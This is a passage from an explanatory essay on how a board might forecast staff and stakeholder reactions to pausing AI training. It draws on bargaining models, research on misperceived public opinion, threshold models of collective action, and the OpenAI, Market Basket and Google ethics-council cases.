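A numerical forecast needs a scale. Suppose that the board wants a 90-day pause and that the possible outcomes run from 0 to 100 days. Each stakeholder has a *position*, the number of days it wants. It has a *capability*, its power to affect the outcome if it uses everything it has, and a *salience* in the forecasters' sense. The simplest forecast is the average position, with each stakeholder weighted by capability times salience:

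forecast = sum of (capability × salience × position) ÷ sum of (capability × salience)

A powerful stakeholder that hardly cares therefore counts for little, as does a weak one that cares intensely. Here are some invented figures for the pause:

| Stakeholder | Position (days) | Capability | Salience | Weight | Weight × position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 90 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 72 |
| Researchers | 20 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 |
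| Investors | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cloud supplier | 40 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Total | | | | 1.6 | 80 |

The forecast is 80 ÷ 1.6, or 50 days. Suppose the researchers care as much as anyone and the board has underestimated their salience, which should be 1.0. Their weight then rises to 1.0, and the forecast falls to 96 ÷ 2.4, or 40 days.

The same mistake about the cloud supplier would matter much less. Raising its salience from 0.2 to 1.0 gives a forecast of 48 days, because the supplier has half the researchers' capability and its position is close to the average. A board with time for only one set of interviews should therefore talk to the researchers. Disagreement about capability can matter more than either mistake. If a second mapper gave the board a capability of 0.4 instead of 0.8, the original forecast of 50 days would drop to about 37.

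Stated positions are also risky inputs because, as Golub points out, the formula has no penalty for extreme demands. If the investors would accept a 30-day pause but claim to want none, the forecast drops from 59 days to 50. When stakeholders have said nothing, the mapper has to guess what they want, and people are often bad at that.

Political scientists call this formula the *compromise model*, and there is an argument for it from game theory. In the Nash bargaining solution, the parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over having no agreement. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén (2006) explain in *Evidence with insight* that the weighted average is roughly that outcome if each party's dissatisfaction grows with the square of its distance from what it wants.

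### Bargaining round by round

Taking the weighted average amounts to assuming that the stakeholders meet once and settle. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, built a model in which they pressure one another in pairs. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) describes the original version and a more elaborate successor.

The original version needs only position, capability and salience. The investors, for example, challenge the researchers if they expect a better result than from leaving them alone, in which case nothing might change or the researchers might drift towards the middle of the range. The model sets the chance that the researchers resist a challenge equal to their salience, so at a salience of 0.2 they give in four times out of five. If they resist, the investors' odds of winning depend on the relative power of the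 two sides, including any help they expect from others. The researchers make the same calculation about the investors, and each side also estimates how the other sees the contest.

A wrong salience estimate can do more damage here than in the weighted average. If the researchers' true salience is 1.0, they never give in without a fight, and investors who expected an easy win start a conflict instead.

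The newer version has a fourth input, which Bueno de Mesquita calls resolve, although a higher score means more flexibility. A stakeholder with a score of 0 refuses any compromise, and one with a score of 100 would accept any deal. Every stakeholder plays a game with every other one, once from each side, so four stakeholders play 12 games in a round. A round goes roughly as follows:

1. Each player decides whether to make the other a proposal, which can be a full demand or a compromise.
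2. The other player can accept, make a counter-offer or try coercion. A player under coercion either backs down or resists, and resistance leads to a costly clash.
3. The model discards proposals that aren't credible. Unless coercion has worked, a proposal counts only if the move it requires is within the recipient's flexibility.
4. Each player moves to the weighted average of the credible proposals it has received. The weighted average of all the credible proposals, smoothed with those of neighbouring rounds, is the forecast at that stage.
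5. Players revise their beliefs about whether the others prefer coercion to compromise and whether they retaliate. Their capability, salience and flexibility can change as well.

The game ends when another round would leave the players worse off on the whole. In the example, the investors might win over the cloud supplier in the first round and face the board with more support in the second, a sequence that a single average can't represent. But simulating these rounds makes the model much more complicated. Bueno de Mesquita himself chose the rules for estimating costs and ending the game, and he describes some of them as arbitrary.

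### The CIA's "90 percent"

The best-known claim for the original model is that it was right 90% of the time. The figure comes from Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst who published evaluations of the agency's experience in 1995 and 2002. Bueno de Mesquita says it covers more than 1,700 cases, while Feder, quoted by the Hoover Institution, speaks of tests on "scores of issues". Feder also says the forecasts were made before the events, which strengthens the evidence.

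Experts on the countries and issues concerned estimated who the players were, what they wanted and how much they cared, and the model made its predictions from those estimates. The obvious baseline is the experts' own predictions, and the forecasting researcher Kesten Green pointed out in 2002 that these were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out half of the result. When the model and the experts disagreed, the model was right, and by Feder's count it hit the "bull's eye" about 60% of the time, twice as often as the experts.

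So the 90% seems to include forecasts that were only roughly right. The comparison of 60% with 30% is more impressive, but it depends on what Feder counted as a bull's eye, and Bueno de Mesquita concedes that most of the published assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy.

In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) quotes and answers two further objections from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied expert forecasters for decades. One is that a 90% hit rate means little if the questions are easy, since anyone can predict that it won't rain in Phoenix. He responds with a list of the questions, including who would replace Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether a coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. These don't sound easy, but the CIA has not declassified when it asked them, and a succession becomes much easier to forecast as the day approaches.

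Tetlock also objects that individual experts are a weak baseline, because simple averaging usually beats them. Feder's comparison with the experts doesn't resolve this objection. Testing whether the bargaining rounds add anything would require putting the same inputs into a weighted average.

Bueno de Mesquita tested his newer model against a different simple rule, the assumption that nothing would change. Using data from 1980, he predicted how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year from 1981 to 2008. The simple rule was more accurate in the 1980s, and the model was generally more accurate after about 1990. But he ran the test long after most of those years had passed and estimated one input from a theory he had published in 2009, so hindsight could have influenced the set-up even though the data were from 1980.

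### Testing the models on 162 European decisions

*Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles* says that political scientists very rarely test the accuracy of different models against each other. The largest early test is in *The European Union Decides* (2006), a book edited by Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman, Christopher Achen and Thomas König. The researchers took 66 legislative proposals from before the EU's 2004 enlargement and identified 162 controversial issues in them. For each issue, they placed the 15 member states, the Commission and the Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100, used what experts told them to estimate how much each one cared about the issue (its salience), and recorded where the final law fell on the same scale. They measured capability mostly with the Shapley–Shubik index, the share of possible coalitions in which a member's votes turn a losing side into a winning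 one.

The compromise model predicted best. Schneider and colleagues report that models based on the EU's formal procedures did worst, and that Bueno de Mesquita's original model did only slightly better. His model had matched the compromise model in 1994 on a smaller set of EU decisions, a result they attribute to luck.

Yet even the compromise model typically missed by 17 to 27 points, depending on the voting rule and procedure. According to Golub, Achen compared the models for the book in *Evaluating political decision-making models* and found that a plain average of the positions did just as well. Estimating capability and salience had added no accuracy. In the pause example, the plain average is 37.5 days, and on this evidence the board has no good reason to prefer the weighted figure of 50. An error of 17 to 27 days would also be larger than the 12.5-day gap between them.

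One likely reason is that formal power was a poor guide to which countries got their way. Golub cites many studies in which countries with more votes did no better than those with fewer, or did worse. Finland came closer to getting its way than France, Germany or Italy.

Bueno de Mesquita reanalyzed the data with his newer model. The table shows the average error in points when every player is assumed to have equal capability, an assumption that generally fitted the outcomes better than the voting index did. The weighted average is therefore weighted by salience alone, and the median is the position with half of the total weight on either side.

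| Issues | Newer model | Original model | Weighted average | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 with data on flexibility | 8.9 | 21.5 | 11.8 | 29.4 |
| 37 with no earlier policy to fall back on | 16.9 | 29.4 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| 111 that were new | 23.4 | 31.1 | 23.8 | 27.9 |
| All 162 | 22.8 | 30.2 | 22.5 | 28.2 |

In every row, the weighted average beat the original model, which had the 90% record at the CIA, by 7 to 10 points. For comparison, someone who always answered 50 would miss by an average of 25 points if the outcomes were spread evenly along the scale.

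The newer model beat the average on the nine issues with complete data and on the 37 with no fallback, and roughly matched it elsewhere. Bueno de Mesquita argues that this is unsurprising. He designed his models for disputes in which threats matter, but EU governments seldom make threats because they bargain with each other year after year and prefer to agree. He also had no data on flexibility for the 162 issues, so he gave everyone a score of 50. His defence is reasonable, and a fight over a training pause may well be closer to his kind of dispute than to a vote on food labels. But nine issues are very few, and the outcomes were already known when he ran the test. Another team's version of the Nash solution reduced the average error on all 162 issues to 19.5.

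The quality of the data is also disputed. Three-quarters of the recorded outcomes are multiples of ten, which suggests fairly rough measurement. The political scientist Jonathan Slapin argued in 2014 that measurement error might explain why procedural models looked so weak. *Testing models of legislative decision making with measurement error* replies with simulations of more realistic preferences and concludes that Slapin's result depended on an unrealistic assumption about preferences. In earlier work reviewed by Junge and Koenig (2007), the predictions changed with how researchers described preferences, but hardly changed with which account of the procedure they used. A board with limited time would probably do better to check what people want than to buy a more elaborate model.

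### A settlement or a walkout

The European tests scored forecasts of a point on a scale. Such forecasts suit a law, which can be stricter or looser, and some outcomes of a pause, such as the length that the board and its investors eventually agree on. They don't suit a revolt, because a weighted average always falls between the most extreme positions and moves smoothly as the inputs change. Correcting the researchers' salience from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the forecast by only ten days. At OpenAI, where Sutskever made a similar mistake, nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

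The models also treat each stakeholder as a single actor. A salience of 0.2 for "researchers" could mean that all of them are mildly interested, or that a fifth are furious and the rest don't care. In the second case, whether the others follow if that fifth quit depends on how colleagues respond to one another, which none of the inputs describes.

Bueno de Mesquita's newer model does allow for a breakdown, since a game between two players can end in a damaging clash. But the European tests measured only how far the predicted policy was from the actual one, so they don't show how well the model forecasts clashes. A board also can't infer the chance of reversal from a forecast of 40 days. Bueno de Mesquita often varies the inputs to produce a range around his predictions, but a range of 25 to 55 days would still cover only settlements in which the researchers are there to resume training.

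## How well decision-makers guess what other people want

A board that maps its stakeholders has to judge each one's position and how much they care, and often it guesses. Psychologists and political scientists have checked many such guesses against what people wanted, and most were poor. The errors go in both directions, so a board can miss real opposition or retreat from opposition that barely exists.

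### Imagining and asking

*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments, which found no consistent evidence that imagining being another person helps people judge that person more accurately. This is the usual advice, and about 68% of 336 online workers who read descriptions of the tests predicted that following it would help. The early experiments included reading emotions in faces and spotting lies. In nine later ones, participants predicted things such as a partner's opinions or a stranger's taste in films. On one measure of accuracy, participants who imagined the other person's viewpoint did slightly worse than those who weren't asked to, and on two others there was no clear difference. Imagining made people rely somewhat less on their own opinions, but whatever they used instead was no more accurate.

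In the last experiment, one member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would answer 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors used any strategy they liked. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. A third group, which the earlier experiments did not have, first spent five minutes asking their partners about half or all of the statements.

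| What the predictor did | Average error (scale points) | Exactly right, out of 20 | Believed exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Someone guessing at random would get about three right. Asking helped a good deal, but people who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. The statements were largely unrelated, so the answer to one didn't help people predict the others. A board that asks researchers about their workload may likewise learn nothing about how they would react to a pause.

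Unlike the couples, who had no obvious reason to mislead each other, employees sometimes have reason to mislead the people they work with. In another of the experiments, business students played either a manager who expected promotion or a senior partner who privately doubted it. They held a 20-minute performance appraisal and then predicted each other's views of the manager. Among students who weren't told to imagine the other person's perspective, the correlation between predictions and real views was only 0.10 to 0.30, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was lower on all four questions among students who were told to do so. A long conversation can apparently leave both people ignorant of what the other thinks, perhaps because neither wants to raise the awkward question. A director who has talked to the team may therefore still not know what its members think.

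### One's own reaction as evidence

People also tend to use themselves as a guide. They usually think a choice is more common if they made it themselves, a pattern known as the *false consensus effect*. In *The False Consensus Effect*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a large advertising board. Students who refused would still get their course credit. When the sign read "Repent", exactly half agreed. Those who agreed estimated that 64% of students would agree, while those who refused estimated 23%.

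Some of this gap is reasonable. Suppose that a student has no idea what share *p* of other students will agree, so every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The student's own agreement is then a single observation that favours high values. Weighting each possible share by *p* and taking the average gives

∫*p*² d*p* ÷ ∫*p* d*p* = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3.

By the same reasoning, a student who refuses should estimate one-third. Over both signs used in the experiment, the students' average estimates were 62% and 33%, very close to the calculated values. But the students already knew something about their peers from living among them, so they should have given their own choices less weight than the calculation does.

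The calculation also assumes that the person guessing is a typical member of the group. A director who has read the test results, has no shares to lose and has just voted for a pause is very unlike most employees. Adding the other directors who voted for the pause doesn't help, since they were included because they favour it. Sutskever's expectation that OpenAI's staff would not feel strongly may have come partly from this kind of reasoning, though his testimony doesn't make that clear.

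Later research supports the basic pattern. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, describes a 1985 meta-analysis in which Mullen and colleagues combined 115 tests and found a moderate effect. It also describes a 2024 study in which Furnas and LaPira found that unelected people with political influence, such as lobbyists and journalists, gave estimates of public opinion that leaned towards their own views.

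### Politicians and their voters

Politicians should be better at this than most people, since misjudging voters can cost them their jobs. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, tested American state legislators and candidates for those seats in 2012 and 2014. They asked what percentage of people in the politician's district supported a policy, and compared the answers with a very large opinion survey. These are the averages for 2014:

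| Policy | Actual support (%) | Politicians' estimate (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84 | 48 | −36 |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57 | 39 | −18 |
| Police may question anyone they suspect of being in the country illegally | 38 | 50 | +12 |
| Abortion always legal | 55 | 46 | −9 |
| Legal status for some illegal immigrants | 46 | 37 | −9 |
| Same-sex marriage | 57 | 50 | −7 |
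| Employers may refuse to cover birth control on religious grounds | 44 | 47 | +4 |

In all seven cases, politicians overestimated how conservative the public was, by about 14 points on average. Individual politicians' errors averaged at least that much, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out in the table. Politicians in both parties overestimated the public's conservatism, but Republicans did so more than Democrats.

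Yet politicians in more liberal districts gave more liberal estimates. They had a fair idea of how their district compared with others but misjudged the overall level of liberal opinion. A board could easily make the same mistake. It might know that researchers will dislike a pause more than the sales team will, but still be wrong by 30 percentage points about how many researchers object.

Politicians outside the United States make the same error. Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023), in *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, and 81% of them overestimated the public's conservatism. But Canadian and German politicians thought the public was more liberal on immigration than it was. Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues, in *Inaccurate Politicians*, also used interviews with 866 politicians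 in four countries, who made more than 10,000 estimates. The politicians were hardly more accurate than ordinary citizens. They regularly got wrong which side had a majority, and they misjudged their own party's voters as well.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Broockman and Skovron suspected that politicians hear from an unrepresentative set of people. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the House of Representatives. But when Pilet and colleagues asked citizens in their four countries about their opinions and contact with politicians, conservatives were consistently more active only on pensions. Unequal contact may explain much of the American error, but it can't fully explain the error elsewhere. The lean to the right also isn't universal among elites. In a Niskanen Center interview about research on unelected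 elites, the interviewer noted that the results supported a general conservative bias less than they supported the idea that people project their own opinions onto others.

How accurate politicians' guesses appear also depends on how researchers ask the question. Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026), in *Beyond the mean*, asked nearly 800 Canadian municipal politicians to place their average constituent on a left-right scale, and then to show the spread of the whole population by placing 20 tokens along the same scale. The average of the tokens was only about half as biased as the single answer, so some earlier results probably understate what politicians know. Politicians tended to place the first tokens near their own position and only then consider other people.

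This is consistent with the finding that imagining doesn't help, because the tasks are different. Imagining one person's day produces a vivid guess about that person, while placing 20 tokens forces someone to account for everybody, including the people who didn't come to mind first. Each director on a board could distribute 20 tokens, each standing for 5% of staff, along a scale from "glad of the pause" to "ready to resign". Nobody has shown that this works for employees, but it would take only ten minutes and would at least show how many people each director expects to be ready to resign.

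### Opposition that people imagine

The largest error in the American table was about a safety rule, background checks for gun buyers. Politicians thought just under half of their constituents supported the checks, but 84% did. A legislator who believed that estimate would expect a hard fight over a measure that most voters wanted.

Ordinary people make a similar mistake about climate policy. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action*, interviewed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, and 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. When asked what share of their compatriots would say the same, people guessed 43% on average, according to Our World in Data. The guesses were too low in every country.

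These low guesses are compatible with the false consensus effect, even though a majority who are willing to pay and assume others are like them might be expected to guess too high. The effect is that supporters guess higher than opponents, and both groups can still guess too low. If supporters guessed 48% and opponents 32%, for instance, the average would be 43%, with the usual gap between the two groups.

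The 26-point difference is between what people say and what others think they would say. Saying yes to an interviewer doesn't commit anyone to paying. If only half of the 69% would pay, the true figure would be under 35%, and the guess of 43% would be too high as a forecast of behaviour. So the survey is good evidence that people misjudge one another's stated opinions, and much weaker evidence about how many would accept the cost of a policy. A board that asks staff about a pause may similarly overestimate opposition, because staff can threaten to resign without committing themselves to leaving.

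These results also don't show that people underestimate support for AI regulation, or for a pause at their own company. Canadian and German politicians underestimated how conservative the public was on immigration. Whether people overestimate or underestimate opposition seems to depend on the issue and on who is guessing, so a board can't correct its estimate by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

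### From voters to several hundred employees

Directors have some advantages over politicians. They have one decision to think about instead of dozens of issues, and far fewer people to understand. They can find out what employees stand to lose from a pause, such as a bonus tied to a launch date. A company with 770 employees could also ask each of them what they care about, which no legislator can do with a district.

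Other differences make the directors' task harder. Politicians get regular feedback from elections and polls, but a director may never have had a forecast about staff checked. Politicians in these studies also estimated opinions that already existed, but staff who have never considered a pause have no settled opinion of one. What they think a week after the announcement will depend on the reasons they hear and what their colleagues do. The University of Antwerp's *POLPOP III*, a survey of politicians planned for 15 countries in 2025, covers how accurately they judge which way opinion is moving. That is closer to a board's problem, but a board must also predict how people will react to its own decision.

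People may also be more likely to project their own opinions onto groups they feel close to. *Projection in Politicians' Perceptions of Public Opinion* (Sevenans, Walgrave and colleagues, 2023) found that politicians projected their opinions onto their own party's voters more than onto the general public. Directors who think of employees as fellow believers in the company's mission may likewise be especially quick to assume that employees agree with them.

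On balance, the evidence gives a board good reason to distrust its unaided guesses. The politicians' errors are only a rough guide to how large the board's own would be, but they are still useful for testing an estimate. If directors estimate that 20% of staff would oppose a pause, an error of 14 points would put the true figure at 6% or 34%. The board would have a few unhappy people to talk to in the first case, but could lose whole teams in the second. The forecast of who would leave is even more uncertain, because staff who oppose a pause won't necessarily resign.

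### Why a few familiar people can mislead

Directors mostly hear about staff from a handful of executives they get to know well, and knowing people well makes guesses feel safer than they are. Eyal and colleagues tested how well members of couples and pairs of strangers could predict the other person's answers to 21 opinion statements. Without special instructions, strangers predicted an average of 3.4 answers exactly but believed they had got 8.3 right. Partners predicted 4.6 and believed they had got 13.4. Partners' predictions did correlate better with the actual answers (0.33, against 0.07 for strangers), but their confidence exceeded that of strangers by much more than their accuracy did. In the experiment where people could ask the other person, confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy.

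Those partners were at least predicting the person they knew. A director who uses familiar executives to predict hundreds of other people also has a sampling problem. Suppose the directors talk to the same eight executives every week for 50 weeks, and one of the eight opposes a pause. They have had 400 conversations and heard opposition in about 12.5% of them. If they had talked to 400 randomly chosen employees, the usual margin of error would be about 3 points either way. But they have heard only eight people's opinions, 50 times each. If 60% of the staff oppose the pause, the directors' estimate is wrong by more than 47 points, and another year of meetings with the same executives won't improve it.

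Repetition feels like confirmation because each meeting brings new details and the same conclusion. But the eight people may agree for reasons unrelated to what the staff want. They hear one another's arguments and have similar pay packages, and junior employees may be careful about what they tell them. An executive who supports the pause is also subject to false consensus, so the director may be combining one person's projection about the staff with another's.

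Choosing the executive with the best feel for the company may not solve this. *Do Political Leaders Understand Public Opinion Better than Backbenchers?* (2025) found that politicians think their leaders are especially good at judging public opinion, but the leaders' estimates were no more accurate than anyone else's. A reputation for knowing the mood of the staff is similarly weak evidence unless someone has kept a record of that person's predictions. If an executive says "people will be fine with it", it would be more useful to ask how many people they have asked, which teams those people work in, and whether any disagreed.

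## How individual objections turn into a collective revolt

Even if the directors learn exactly what every employee thinks of the pause, they could still fail to foresee a revolt. Most people decide whether to sign a protest letter or walk out based partly on how many colleagues have already done so. Staff at two companies can therefore hold almost identical views and react very differently.

### A hundred people in a square

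Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives the standard account of how individual objections turn into collective action. A person's *threshold* is the number or share of others who must act before that person joins in. At that point the benefits of joining start to exceed the drawbacks, so the threshold depends on what people stand to lose as well as on how strongly they object. For example, Granovetter expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured ones.

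Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters are enough for the next person, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold has risen from 49.50 to 49.51, and the number of rioters has fallen from 100 to 1.

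The general rule is short. If *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) is the share acting at step *t*, then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. The first crowd reaches that point at 100% and the second at 1%.

This limits how certain a forecast can be. Suppose a forecaster knows 99 of the thresholds exactly and thinks the remaining one is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The best forecast of a mass riot is then 50%, the same as a guess by somebody who knows nothing, and more interviews with the other 99 people won't improve it. The expected number of rioters is 50.5, which is not a possible outcome.

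An even spread of thresholds is contrived, but Granovetter found similar jumps with a bell-shaped one. He kept the average threshold at 25 and gradually increased the standard deviation. The final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation reached roughly 12.2. He also considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds. Just over half of them would end with one rioter or none, because by chance they lacked someone to start the riot or someone to follow. So if staff stayed quiet after the last unpopular decision, that is weaker evidence than a board might think that they will stay quiet after the next one.

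Friendships also affect whether a person joins. In one of his examples, a person with a threshold of 50% sees 48 people out of 100 rioting and would stay out if everyone counted equally. But 20 of the 100 are friends, 15 of them rioting, and friends count double. The weighted share of rioters is then 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins.

Some revolts are still predictable. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) dropped the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. They ran simulations at Granovetter's critical point, with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When everyone kept strictly to their threshold, about a quarter of the groups of 100 ended in nearly full participation and the rest stalled. When people made occasional errors, about 3% of the time on average, all the groups eventually reached full participation,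 because someone eventually acted early and filled the gap between thresholds. Groups of 1,000 got there faster, while groups of ten stayed unpredictable. A forecaster might therefore be fairly confident about a large workforce whose thresholds are clearly low, but much less confident about a company's ten executives.

The same errors also started some revolts in groups that had too few instigators, which made those groups harder to predict. These results come from simulations, and Macy and Evtushenko note that Granovetter's original article contained no empirical tests. Boards also don't have lists of their employees' thresholds.

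The model can still help shape a forecast. If staff respond to one another, a protest that passes 30% of them will probably grow much larger. A board that sees a 40% chance of at least 10% of staff signing might reasonably put the chance of at least 30% signing at 37%, and of at least 60% signing at 35%. If everyone decided independently, suitable forecasts for the same three levels would be 40%, 15% and 3%.

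### Views that people hide

According to the economist Timur Kuran, one reason thresholds are so hard to measure is that people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, which he calls *preference falsification*. As a result, a government that seems unshakeable can lose its support after a "slight surge in the opposition's apparent size", even one with trivial causes (Kuran, quoted in Appel's *Why Revolutions Appear Out Of Nowhere*, 2011). Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that people dislike falsifying their preferences and that doing so has drawbacks. This helps to explain why they can stop so quickly once it seems safe.

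Employees also have a reason to hide their views. If 10% of a company's staff tell their managers that they oppose a pause, the true figure might be 10% or 50%, because managers can't tell how many of the others are keeping quiet about their opposition. People who would welcome a pause may also keep quiet if everyone around them appears keen to move fast. Once a revolt is clearly winning, the board's remaining supporters have a reason to hide their support and sign the employees' letter.

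Kuran adds that a revolution looks inevitable afterwards because it brings hidden conflicts into the open. Interviews after a revolt are therefore a poor guide to how visible it was beforehand. For this reason, OpenAI's directors deserve some leniency for not foreseeing the staff revolt, at least before the Friday they fired Sam Altman.

### What a signature count tells people

Something is *common knowledge* in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose ten researchers each hear in private that nine of the ten object to a pause, and each objector would sign a protest if they were sure five others would. None of them can tell whether the others have heard the figure, so each expects the rest to hold back, and nobody signs. Reading the figure aloud with all ten in the room removes that doubt without changing anyone's mind about the pause.

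A public signature count works like the announcement, because each employee learns from it how many colleagues have signed and knows that everyone else can see the number. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the leading AI companies, displayed the total at the top of its web page. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination.

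Organisers can also collect names privately and publish only when they have enough. In the second crowd, the riot stopped at one person because nobody had a threshold of 1. If 30 people had agreed in confidence to act together, everyone with a threshold of 30 or less would have joined them, and the riot would have grown to all 100 people. This puts a board that waits for a count before reacting at a disadvantage. Most of OpenAI's staff had already signed their letter when it became public, so the most uncertain part of the process was over before outsiders could see it.

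### Leaving, protesting and leaving together

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that members of an organisation that disappoints them can leave (*exit*) or stay and complain (*voice*). He thought that easy exit often weakens voice, because the people who care most leave first. In threshold terms, if the person with threshold 0 resigns quietly, nobody is left to start the protest. But Hirschman later concluded that exit and voice had reinforced each other in East Germany in 1989, as people who saw others leaving grew bolder about protesting.

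Both exit and voice are risky for one employee acting alone. A simple version of the calculation shows what changes when another employer offers jobs to the whole group. Say that joining a protest is worth *b* to an employee, and that it costs *c* if nobody else joins. The cost shrinks as the share *r* of colleagues who join grows, because a company can't easily punish everyone. The employee joins when

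*b* ≥ *c*(1 − *r*), or *r* ≥ 1 − *b*/*c*.

If *b* is 20 and *c* is 100, the threshold is 80%. An offer of similar work at similar pay might cut *c* to 25, which lowers the threshold to 20%. If *c* falls below 20, the employee will act without waiting for anyone else. An offer to the whole group lowers everyone's threshold on the same day without making anyone angrier, as Microsoft's offer did at OpenAI. An opinion survey taken the week before would not have detected that change.

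### Signs to watch for

These mechanisms suggest what should move a forecast:

| Sign | Effect on the chance of a revolt |
|---|---|
| A well-liked senior person resigns publicly within a day | Raises it, because colleagues can see that someone has gone first |
| Staff publish a letter with names and a running total | Raises it, especially if the first total is large |
| Another employer offers to hire the whole group | Raises it sharply |
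| Staff have protested before and managers gave way | Raises it |
| Anonymous surveys find much more opposition than signed ones | Raises it, because people are hiding their views |
| Leaving would cost people unvested shares or a work visa | Lowers it |
| Objectors leave one at a time without saying why | Lowers it, though the company still loses them |
| Respected colleagues who have seen the evidence defend the decision | Lowers it |

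Nobody has tested this list as a forecasting tool, and the size of each adjustment is a matter of judgement. Money is especially hard to account for because the prospect of forfeiting shares discourages people from resigning, while a decision that threatens their shares gives them a reason to fight it. Half of the signs appear only after the announcement, when it is too late to choose a different intervention. Before then, a board can look at past protests, compare signed and anonymous surveys, find out what people would lose by leaving, and ask which rivals are hiring.

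### Market Basket, 2014

Market Basket, a family-owned supermarket chain in New England, had 71 stores and about 25,000 employees when its board dismissed the chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, on 23 June 2014. His cousin Arthur S. Demoulas led the rival branch of the family that controlled the board. The two sides had fought for decades over who should run the company and how much of its money should go to shareholders, and the dispute did not involve safety.

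The employees had no union, but on 18 July warehouse workers and drivers stopped deliveries. Two days later the company fired eight of the organisers, but the protest grew. Thousands of people came to rallies, customers shopped elsewhere, and the shelves emptied. On 27 August the rival shareholders agreed to sell their 50.5% of the company to Arthur T. Demoulas for more than $1.5 billion, and he returned to work.

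The case fits the threshold account in some ways. Managers who had worked with Demoulas for years acted early and in public. Firing eight of them might have prevented a protest in June, but by late July thousands of colleagues had seen that they were not alone. The employees used voice far more than exit. Most store employees kept coming to work, where they put up signs supporting Demoulas and asked customers to stay away.

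The case also shows two things that the threshold model leaves out. First, the model counts how many people take part but not who they are, and a few hundred warehouse workers and drivers could shut down 71 stores. A board forecasting whether its decision will be reversed therefore has to ask which people might stop work as well as how many. Second, the stoppage came 25 days after the dismissal. A forecaster who predicted no walkout within seven days would have been right, but would have wrongly concluded that staff would not walk out at all.

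Eleven years later, Market Basket went through a similar dispute. A new board majority suspended Demoulas in May 2025, along with two of his children and several executives, and dismissed him in September. This time there was no comparable walkout and the stores kept trading. Anyone who had treated 2014 as proof of how the staff would behave would have been badly wrong. The suspensions may have removed the people most likely to walk out first, or the workforce may have changed, or cared less about a second family quarrel. The facts fit all of these explanations.

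### Google's ethics council, 2019

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI, including facial recognition and fairness. This is the safety-motivated case of the two, because Google set up the council at least partly to reduce the risk of harm. It was a weak measure, since the council could only give advice.

Many employees objected to one council member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Critics also questioned the choice of a drone company's chief executive. One of the eight members, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined to serve. Employees published a petition against James on 1 April and collected about 2,500 signatures. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before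 it had met.

Google's parent company had about 100,000 employees at the time, so roughly 2.5% of them signed. A forecast that no more than 10% of staff would sign a protest would have been correct, but the intervention still collapsed. A small protest can be enough to reverse a decision that the people who made it don't value much. Google lost only an advisory body that had not yet given any advice, whereas Market Basket's owners had to give up control of a company worth billions.

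The protesters also had practice. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it. That November about 20,000 staff walked out over how the company handled sexual harassment. By 2019 everyone at Google knew that colleagues would join a protest, and knew that everyone else knew it too, so being the first to object carried unusually little risk.

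A survey asking employees whether they supported an external ethics council would probably have misled Google. Employees who wanted outside oversight of AI were among the most likely to sign the petition against this council, so a survey a week earlier might have found strong support. Google needed to forecast how employees would react to the council's eight members in particular.

### Staff who want more restraint

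Employees sometimes revolt because their company is too reckless, as they did over Project Maven. In 2026 this became the more visible kind of pressure at the leading AI companies.

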